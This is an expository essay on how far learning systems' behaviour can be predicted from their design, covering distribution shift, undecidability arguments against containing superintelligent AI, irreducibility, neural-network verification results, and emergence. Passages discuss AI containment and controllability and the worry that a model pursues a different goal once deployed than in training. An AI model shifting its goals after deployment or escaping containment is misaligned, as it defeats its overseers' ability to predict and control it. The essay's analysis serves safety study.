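# Predicting the behaviour of learning systems from their design

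## Design, learning and open environments: what is being predicted

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on values that it adjusts from data or experience. For example, the programmers of a modern spam filter write a learning procedure rather than a list of suspicious phrases. The procedure works through thousands of old messages, each labelled "spam" or "not spam", and adjusts a score for every word until the filter sorts most of the messages correctly. Although the programmers know the whole procedure, they do not know what the finished filter will do with a future message from a bank, because that depends on the scores that the procedure set and on what the message says.

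How much of such a system's behaviour a person can work out in advance depends on what they know about the system and what exactly they want to predict. Two people can disagree about it for a long time simply because they have different cases in mind.

### The parts of a learning system

The *architecture* of a model is its fixed structure, meaning the components and connections set before any training. In a simple spam filter, this is little more than a sum of one score per word and a threshold for the total. A neural network has layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. The arithmetic of one unit is simple, and whatever is hard to predict comes from very many units acting together, which is why people discuss emergence in these networks.

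A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine its outputs. The filter might have a weight of +2.1 for "lottery" and −0.8 for "agenda", while a large language model has many billions of weights that are harder to interpret. *Training* is the process that sets the weights. The program produces an output for an example, compares it with the right answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next example.

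Two teams can run identical code and get different filters if one trains on a hospital's mail and the other on a university's, so the code is only part of the design. The *training recipe* is everything the designers choose: architecture, data, update rule, and the objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to improve. Even the recipe doesn't fully determine the filter, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the *seed* fixes these random choices. If a team retrains a neural-network filter with seed 2 instead of seed 1, the two versions may agree on nearly all mail but disagree on a few unusual messages.

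Some learning systems act as well as classify. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. A cleaning robot's policy might include "when the bumper touches something, turn left". In *reinforcement learning* (RL), actions followed by higher reward become more likely. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt and tends to find dirt shortly after turning left, it will turn left more often, whether or not its designers intended this.

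### When use differs from training

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For a program that predicts labels, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, gives the condition as P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), where x is the input, y is the correct answer and P is the probability of the two occurring together. The inputs may change, as when a filter trained on English mail starts to receive Portuguese. The correct answers may also change while the inputs look the same. For example, if a legitimate supplier adopts an invoice layout that only fraudsters used before, no one could detect the change from how the incoming mail looks.

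More can change after training when a system acts on its environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates these changes on a small grid where an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The agent may start from the right side of the grid after training from the bottom. Obstacles that stood still may begin to move one cell at every step. Everything the agent observes may appear one cell away from its true position. The rewards may also change. In one variant, the penalty for each step rises from a hundred-thousandth of the reward for reaching the target to a tenth of it, so a long, careful detour that was worthwhile becomes a net loss. The taxonomy also includes changes in how a computer carries out the policy, which leave everything outside the agent the same.

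*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a shift does not by itself mean failure, and that no general rule connects the size of a shift with the size of the harm. A change confined to rare cases can matter a great deal even if the average score stays the same.

An *open environment* is a setting whose possible situations nobody can list in advance and which may change, partly in response to the system. Chess is closed because its rules generate every possible position, even though the number of positions is enormous. A public road is open, and so is an inbox, because spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts to block them. A system's own behaviour can also change which situations it meets, even when the rules of its environment stay fixed. A cleaning robot that has learned to keep to the walls will meet more skirting boards and trailing cables than its designers saw in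 trials where it wandered around the middle of the room.

Predicting a system's behaviour also depends on when it stops learning. Many systems learn before release and then run with frozen weights, so a spam filter of this kind is the same on day 500 as on day 1, although the mail it receives has changed. Others keep learning in use, for example from users who press "report spam", so the system itself changes too. Developers also commonly keep the weights frozen between occasional updates. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists "drift remediation" among the reasons for such updates, which means restoring a deployed model's accuracy after the data it receives have moved away from its training data. After each update, predictions based on the old weights may no longer hold.

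### Turing's pupil and Simon's ant

Alan Turing described this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), before there were learning systems of any size. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through reward and punishment signals. He saw that the idea might seem paradoxical to readers, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever its history, and so should not change. He answered that learning changes only more limited and temporary rules, which in present terms are the weights, while the underlying update rule stays constant.

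Turing then observed that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict to some extent what the pupil does. He expected this to hold most strongly late in the education of a machine whose original design was well tried, presumably because the teacher's predictions rest on experience with this pupil and earlier ones of the same design. Like a schoolteacher's, they would depend little on knowledge of the mechanism.

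The same paper also describes a case where acquaintance does not help. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. The program did not learn, and Turing understood it fully and could find any reply by running it, so prediction was difficult only for someone who had just the record of replies.

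*The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant turns aside for a pebble and takes a steep slope at an angle, leaving a track that is hard to describe geometrically. Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, hypothesises that the ant is simple and that the complexity of its track is mostly the complexity of the beach. If so, someone who knew all the ant's rules but had no map of the beach could not predict the track.

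Simon called this an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by asking whether a few simple properties account for the ant's behaviour in that environment or similar ones. He also applied it to human thinking, but he preferred to count a person's large store of remembered information as part of the environment. If we treat a trained network the same way, its weights count largely as environment, because they store information from the training data. A short program can then be simple and fully understood even though the trained system's behaviour is complex and not fully understood.

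### What one may know, what one may predict

Someone predicting a learning system's behaviour may have any of four kinds of knowledge about it. They may know the *code and architecture*, which specify how the system changes with experience, or the *full training recipe*, including the data. They may have the *finished weights*, which let them run the system on any input. Or they may have only a *record of behaviour*, as most customers do. An essay in Nautilus, which argues for an academic discipline of machine behaviour, gives two reasons why studying source code or internal architecture is not enough: the internal states of deep neural networks are hard to interpret, and companies protect their algorithms as intellectual property. Full access to a system's files would remove only the second obstacle.

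What is being predicted also varies. It may be a *single action*, such as whether this car will brake at this crossing; an *average or probability*, such as how many trips in a thousand will end safely; or a *limit that is never crossed*, such as a speed the car will not exceed on any road. An average is of little use for predicting a single action, and a good record over many trips does not establish a limit.

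*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, uses six imaginary self-driving systems to show the gap between an average and a single case. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5%. For one, whether a trip goes well depends almost entirely on how winding the road is; for another, it depends on the fog. Two more depend on both in a fairly regular way. If the last two fail in any pattern, a simple formula cannot capture it. The 62.5% figure would not help a passenger decide whether to set out on a foggy mountain road, but a little extra information would be enough to make a good decision about the first four cars.

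The same paper argues that predicting everything a system does is often unnecessary. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for wording they could not have foreseen, but they need to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive. This coarser prediction may be feasible even when predicting the exact words is not.

### A worked example: two slot machines

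A very small learning program that chooses between two slot machines illustrates these distinctions. It plays each machine once, then always plays the one that paid out. If both paid out or neither did, it tosses a fair coin to decide which to keep playing. The better machine pays out with probability 0.6 and the worse with 0.5.

The program can pick the worse machine in two ways. The better machine may fail while the worse one pays, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Or the two may tie, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the coin then picks the worse machine half the time, which adds 0.25. The total probability is 0.45. Out of 10,000 identical copies with independent outcomes, about 4,500 will settle permanently on the worse machine, and the count will fall within about 100 of that figure about 95% of the time. We can predict this count closely but can hardly predict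 which machine a given copy will settle on, even though every copy runs the same few lines of code.

For any pair of payout chances, the calculation gives (1 − d)/2, where d is the difference between them.

| What the observer knows | The machine one copy will settle on | Share of copies on the worse machine | Will a copy ever switch after its third play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | Unknown | Between 0 and 50%, if the chances stay fixed | No, for certain |
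| The code and the payout chances (the full recipe) | 55% likely to be the better one | 45% | No, for certain |
| One finished copy's stored choice, and the code | Known exactly | Nothing beyond what the code gives | No, for certain |
| Only a record of one copy's plays | Probably the one it has been playing | Unknown | Unproven, however long the record |

The stored choice corresponds to the weights here. By reading it, we can know every later action of that copy, but not whether the next play will pay out.

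More practice before committing makes the individual copy more predictable. Suppose the program plays each machine n times and then commits to the one with the higher total. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this method "explore-first". Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the program commits to the worse machine. It states that the chance of a sum of independent bounded quantities exceeding its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/R), where R is the sum of their squared ranges (MathWorld, *Hoeffding Inequality*). The worse machine's total minus the better machine's has an expected value of −nd, so the program chooses wrongly only if this difference exceeds its expected value by at least nd. There are 2n payouts, each between 0 and 1, so R = 2n and the chance of a wrong choice is at most exp(−nd²). The textbook *Patterns, predictions,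 and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) derives a looser bound, exp(−nd²/4), because it allows each payout a range of 2.

| Tries per machine (n), with d = 0.1 | Upper bound on a wrong choice | Actual chance, approximately | Expected loss over 10,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 450 payouts |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 85 payouts |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.000003 | 100 payouts |

At n = 1 the bound is true but nearly useless. By n = 1,000 a prediction about one copy is about as reliable as most predictions in engineering. The last column gives the expected *regret*, which is how much worse a learner does over time than the best fixed choice in hindsight. It is higher at 1,000 tries than at 100 because the program plays the worse machine 1,000 times to be sure which is better, so making a program more predictable can make it perform worse. Hardt and Recht caution that regret only compares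 the learner with another policy, which may itself be bad. If both machines pay back less than they cost to play, a program with almost no regret still loses money.

All of this assumes that the payout chances are fixed and that each play is independent of the others. Slivkins applies the same model to websites choosing headlines and doctors choosing treatments, and describes the assumption that patients all come from one unchanging population as idealised. If the chances are unknown, we cannot calculate the 45% figure and can tell from the code only that the share of copies on the worse machine is between 0 and 50%. If the chances drift, that share can exceed 50%. For example, if the better machine's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after the trial plays, the 55% of copies that chose it are now on the worse machine and will stay there. If nobody can describe the drift, we can predict neither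 a single copy's behaviour nor the population's.

The last column of the first table still holds despite all of this. No copy switches after its third play, whatever the machines pay, because the program contains no instruction that would make it switch. A reader can check this in a minute because the program is so short. No method can check such a property for every program, because the question is undecidable in general, and in a large learning system most of what matters is in the weights rather than the code.

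## Whether mathematics rules out prediction from code

Anyone who reads the slot-machine program can prove that no copy ever switches after its third play. The common belief that mathematics forbids a similar proof for a capable AI system usually rests on one of three arguments. Each has a sound core but rules out less than people tend to conclude from it. The first starts from the halting problem, a problem about programs that no program can solve in every case. The second concerns processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running them. The third comes from chess, where a weak player cannot foresee a strong player's moves.

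### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

Suppose someone has written such a procedure, Halts(P, x), which always finishes and always gives the right answer for program P and input x. They could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and computes Halts(P, P). If the result is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if the result is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore stops if Halts returned "runs for ever" and runs for ever if Halts returned "stops". Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no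 problem *undecidable* when, as here, no program can answer every case correctly in finite time.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2021, used this result to argue that nobody can build a general detector of harmful AI. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a checker, Harm(R, D), always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm people when it runs on data D.
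2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T stops on I. If T never stops, the program never reaches the harmful part.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible.

The proof does not depend on what counts as harm, so it also applies to a checker for forbidden words or unauthorised payments. *Rice's theorem* extends the result to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and it is easy to check, for example, whether the text is shorter than a hundred lines.

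Alfonseca and colleagues get from all programs to one AI system by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as its input. Predicting what it does on arbitrary data then includes predicting what arbitrary programs do. They conclude that no control strategy can both stop such a machine whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

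The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that advanced AI cannot be fully controllable. He and Mario Brcic have also compiled impossibility results about arbitrary AI systems, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*.

### What undecidability leaves open

The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs. They do not show that any particular program is unpredictable, although writers sometimes read them that way. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), for instance, concludes from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". This is false of many programs. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 will print 5,050, which anyone who knows the formula n(n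 + 1)/2 can find without doing the additions.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard the problem is, but the example now also illustrates this reply. A *busy beaver* is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size that stop. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for programs with five working states was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 other programs of that size stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each five-state program stops and proved that the record stands. Understanding some of these very small programs took decades, but undecidability did not prevent people from understanding all of them.

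A defender of the argument can answer that one fixed program may be able to run all the others. For example, an assistant might execute whatever code its users send. Its own code never changes, but nobody can write a checker that correctly determines, for every possible request, whether it leads to a payment. It may still be easy to establish a limit on what the same assistant can do. If it runs all code in a compartment with no connection to the bank, and the code can't escape, no request can lead to a payment. We can know this even if we can't predict what the assistant will do with any particular request.

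A checker may also be allowed to answer "unknown". The proof rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but a checker that answers only when it can prove the answer can be right every time. An operator could then block every program that the checker does not clear. This is consistent with the result of Alfonseca and colleagues, because they define containment as stopping harmful runs and allowing all others, and this operator would also stop many harmless runs. The practical value of this approach depends on how many harmless runs it stops.

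### Finite machines and machines built to halt

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. Deciding whether a program halts by a given deadline is simpler still, because one can run it until then and check.

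Checking every input can take an enormous amount of computation, however. Melo and colleagues point out that one could check a neural network with an input of L bits on all 2^L inputs. Turing's Manchester program accepted any sixteen-figure number, so it had at most 10^16 inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would finish in 116 days. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with eight bits for each of three colours, has 24,576 bits. There are about 10^7,398 such pictures, too many for any computer to try.

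Melo and colleagues therefore recommend that designers build only systems they can check. Designers would start with a finite set of components proven to have a desired property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. An ordinary feed-forward network, in which data pass through the layers once, always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. Developers can then add a judging program that replaces any output it rejects with a standard output it accepts. The combined system never returns an output that the judge would reject, even if nobody understands how the network works. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

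The problem returns when a model runs in a loop. A language model produces text one piece at a time and may never produce the piece that marks the end, so developers impose a maximum length. This guarantees that each output ends, but not that an agent calling the model repeatedly will stop. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss the combined effect of a hundred. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent, after a set number of steps, into a final state that no input can make it leave. They suggest about 32 such states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. Halting makes questions about a machine's behaviour decidable, but they stress that it does not make the machine safe, and an agent can do plenty of damage before it stops.

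Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected restrictions of this kind. They thought a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and a programming language without limits, and that existing methods of proof would not work on such a machine. This judgement about which machines would be useful does not follow from the undecidability theorem. If restricted systems can do most of what people want, the theorem will matter little in practice.

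### Computational irreducibility

Alfonseca and colleagues open their paper with Turing's 1950 remark that machines often surprised him, largely because he did not do "sufficient calculation to decide what to expect them to do". The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility* suggests that a sufficient calculation may be as long as the machine's own. A process is irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes at least as much work as carrying out those steps.

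A version of Turing's proof with a time limit gives some support to Wolfram's hypothesis. Suppose a checker could always determine, in far fewer than t steps, whether a program stops within t steps. A version of Contrary could run the checker on itself, do the opposite of what it predicts, and still have time to stop within t steps, so the checker would be wrong. Therefore no shortcut works for all programs. Wolfram goes further and expects that many particular processes with very simple rules have no shortcut either.

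His standard examples are elementary *cellular automata*. Each consists of a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Reading the eight assigned values as a binary number gives the rule's number.

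| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New value under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 128 is easy to predict because a 1 survives only between two other 1s, so every finite run of 1s shrinks from both ends. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can, so researchers regard it as irreducible.

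The argument against prediction is that if irreducible behaviour appears in a row of cells with an eight-entry table, it very likely also appears in a network with billions of weights that interacts with a changing world. Predicting such a system from its design would then require a shortcut that does not exist.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that people rarely need every detail. They divided the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value that keeps only part of its information, and looked for a rule that these values follow. For rule 146, they used blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all its cells were 1. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond exactly to one step of rule 128.

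We can check this by hand. Of the 32 possible rows of five cells, only 11111 becomes 111 in the middle after one step of rule 146. Three adjacent 1s therefore require five adjacent 1s one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier, which is three full blocks. A run of 1,001 ones will therefore shrink to 201 after 400 steps, whatever the cells around it are doing. A row with no three adjacent 1s will also never produce them later, so we can prove a permanent limit on a process whose details look random.

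Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on the other 16, including rule 30, and do not know whether more computing power would have helped. Their strongest example is rule 146, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule with such a proof, and the predictable description they found for it is the trivial fact that the pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. To show that less trivial cases exist, they combined two rules in one automaton, in which every cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to predict without tracking the letters. The example is artificial, but engineers build similar systems. For instance, a speed limiter that works independently of a car's steering software keeps the car below its limit however unpredictable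 the steering is.

For a learning system, the difficulty is finding a coarse description whose current value determines its next one. Any two detailed states with the same description must still share a description after the next coarse step. Suppose we describe a chatbot's conversations only as "polite so far" or "not polite so far". Two polite conversations may differ in a detail that makes the next reply polite in one and rude in the other, so knowing that a conversation has been polite so far doesn't let us predict the next reply with certainty. Israeli and Goldenfeld had no formula for finding good descriptions and searched for them by trial, on systems far smaller than any network in use.

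### Whether running a copy counts as prediction

Irreducibility does not prevent someone who has the finished weights from finding out what a system will do by running a copy first. The copy has to go through as many steps as the original, but if it starts earlier or runs on faster hardware, it gives the answer in time to act on it.

A copy run to predict a system's behaviour needs the same input as the original, and the same random numbers if the system uses any. These are easy to supply for a chatbot answering a known question. It is harder to predict whether a self-driving car will brake at a certain crossing next Tuesday, because the developer would need to know in advance what the pedestrians there will do. Someone who has only the training recipe would first have to repeat the training, with the same data and seed, to obtain the weights.

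Running a copy of a system is a good way to predict a single action for an input one already has. It is hardly prediction from design, because the observer learns the answer one case at a time, just as they would by watching the original. To establish a limit on the system's behaviour by simulation alone, one would have to run the copy on every possible input. Philosophers call large-scale behaviour *weakly emergent* if it follows from the rules but only simulation can reveal it.

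### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), applies this idea to prediction. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself, so a weaker player cannot predict all its moves.

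The argument is valid within limits that Arbital sets out. It applies only where perfect play cannot be achieved; at noughts and crosses, a child who knows the best move can predict a perfect opponent. It also assumes that the observer has no machine to help. A reader asks in a comment on the page whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper to predict its moves. In principle a person could, though not within a lifetime, so the argument limits prediction by insight, not by brute calculation.

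A player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that this knowledge is separate from any knowledge about the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how probable you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is identical for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than you saw, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

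The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Belief in Intelligence* with the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the friend's turns, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car.

Such forecasts depend on knowing the goal and the level of competence relative to the difficulty of the task, neither of which is contained in the moves. Yudkowsky would lose his confidence if he thought the friend might prefer to go to the beach. In chess, Elo ratings measure relative competence. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 10/11 of a point per game, with a draw counting half. The ratings are calculated from past results, so the forecast relies on a record of behaviour and requires no knowledge of how either player thinks.

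Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote the procedure that ranked its moves. With a learning system, the designers choose the reward, but training determines what the finished policy pursues. Melo and colleagues describe the worry that a large model may do what its designers intended during training but pursue something else once deployed. If the model keeps its skill in the new situation but not its goal, an observer who relies on the goal it showed in training will make confident but wrong predictions.

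One can correctly forecast the result a system will reach without knowing how it will get there. For example, Yudkowsky can be sure that his friend will get him to the airport without knowing whether the friend will break the speed limit. Knowing a system's goals and competence helps to predict the outcomes it is trying to bring about, but predicting whether it will stay within a limit it has no reason of its own to respect requires a different kind of evidence.

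### Proving limits for a trained network

*Formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, can supply such evidence. For a trained network, the proof starts from the finished weights. The simplest method follows ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

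h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ − h₂.

The quantity 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it lies in [−1, 2]. Replacing negative values with zero puts h₁ in [0, 2]. Similarly, x₂ − x₁ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. The output is then at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. This proves that the output lies in [−1, 2] for infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of tests could do.

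For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, whose inputs lie between l and u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general rule:

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight's contribution is lowest when its input is smallest, and a negative weight's is lowest when its input is largest.

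The bounds in the example are exact, since the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce −1 and 2, but the method's bounds are often too wide. If the output were h₁ + h₂, the method would give [0, 3], although the true maximum is 2. The method adds the largest h₁ to the largest h₂, but h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 0) and h₂ reaches 1 only at (0, 1). An attempt to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5 would therefore return "unknown". The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are too wide, but that they work well in practice.

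One remedy is to divide the inputs and treat each part separately. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, so their sum is at most 2. If x₁ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 0.5, so the sum is at most 2.5, which completes the proof with one division. Verification programs do this automatically, dividing again wherever the bounds are still too wide, a method called *branch and bound*. Another remedy is to express the bounds as linear formulas in the original inputs, so that the program tracks which values can occur together. This makes a large difference in deep networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some of the intermediate bounds, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by nearly 800 in a six-layer one.

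Verifying a network of these units is decidable, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. But the problem is NP-complete, which means every known method that always reaches an answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### The size of networks that can be verified

An annual competition tests what these methods can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 programs on several thousand problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Its results on five sets of problems show that progress has been uneven.

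| Networks | Parameters per network | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

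The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and they recommend a turn. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, the proofs took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. The competition now allows just under two minutes for each proof.

VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but the properties proved for it are narrow. Each concerns small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. A proof that the network still labels a picture of a cat "cat" after such changes doesn't establish how it will label any other picture of a cat.

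Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify. The two in the competition have only two or three layers, and the properties allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255. Another program, ACT, is listed as having proved all 200 transformer properties. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had removed most of the properties it could show to be false, so the set may not expose a program that wrongly reports false properties as proved.

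Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) report in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that verification of language models still relies mainly on probing and testing. The closest the competition comes to verifying a language model is a set of 1,080 properties of two small classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. A property holds if the classifier gives the right answer at every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. A refutation need not involve a real sentence, because most points in such a box do not correspond to any sentence.

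Memory is also a practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single very wide layer can take up 4 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed for the verifier's own calculations. They split one calculation across two graphics processors, which cut the peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. This helps with larger networks but does not change the exponential worst case.

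The verifiers are programs too, and they can be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. On the main set of problems, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They also note that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail on a computer.

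### Guaranteed-safe designs and the model of the environment

These results support a case for building systems around what people can prove. Developers can keep the part that needs a guarantee small and train it so that its behaviour is easy to prove. This lowers accuracy. One image classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the test pictures that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 per colour value. For a similar network that has to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. That loss would be acceptable in many control tasks, since a modest controller with a proof may be more useful than an excellent controller that has none.

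A proof can even cover a controller that never halts. Suppose a set S of states contains the starting state and no dangerous ones, and the controller always takes the system from a state in S to another state in S. The system then never reaches a dangerous state, however long it runs. One group of problems in the competition requires proofs of this kind across a range of states. α,β-CROWN settled all 12, proving six and refuting six.

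However, the prover needs both the controller and a model of its environment to compute the next state, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. In the quadrotor problems from the table, a small neural network approximates the aircraft's real dynamics. α,β-CROWN proved only that the controller is stable under this approximation.

The same difficulty affects a camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures a camera might take on a taxiway. The researchers therefore attached an image generator to the controller. The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and draws the view. Any proof about the combined network covers only the views the generator can draw. If the generator never draws a fuel truck, the proof does not cover a taxiway with one on it.

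Engineers can allow for some error in the model. If the real next state never differs from the predicted one by more than e, they need only prove that the predicted state always stays at least e inside the boundary of S. The guarantee then depends on e, which no one can derive from the controller's code or weights. Engineers have to estimate it from flights, and a gust stronger than any they have measured may push the error above their estimate.

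## Emergence: behaviour that the parts do not show

An engineer has to measure an aircraft in flight to know how far its behaviour will differ from its model. Some researchers think people can likewise learn about intelligent behaviour only by building a system and observing it, because they consider such behaviour *emergent*. Whether this follows depends on what "emergent" means. Writers use the word in several ways, and in one of them emergence makes a system easier to predict.

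### Four meanings of emergence

John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid, where every cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The pattern below, a *glider*, has five live cells, marked #. After four steps, it has the same shape but has moved one cell down and one cell to the right.

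```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

In its least demanding sense, emergence means that a system has properties its parts lack. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*: "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". The glider is emergent in this sense because it travels, although no cell moves. Its movement is also very easy to predict, so we can infer little about predictability from this kind of emergence alone.

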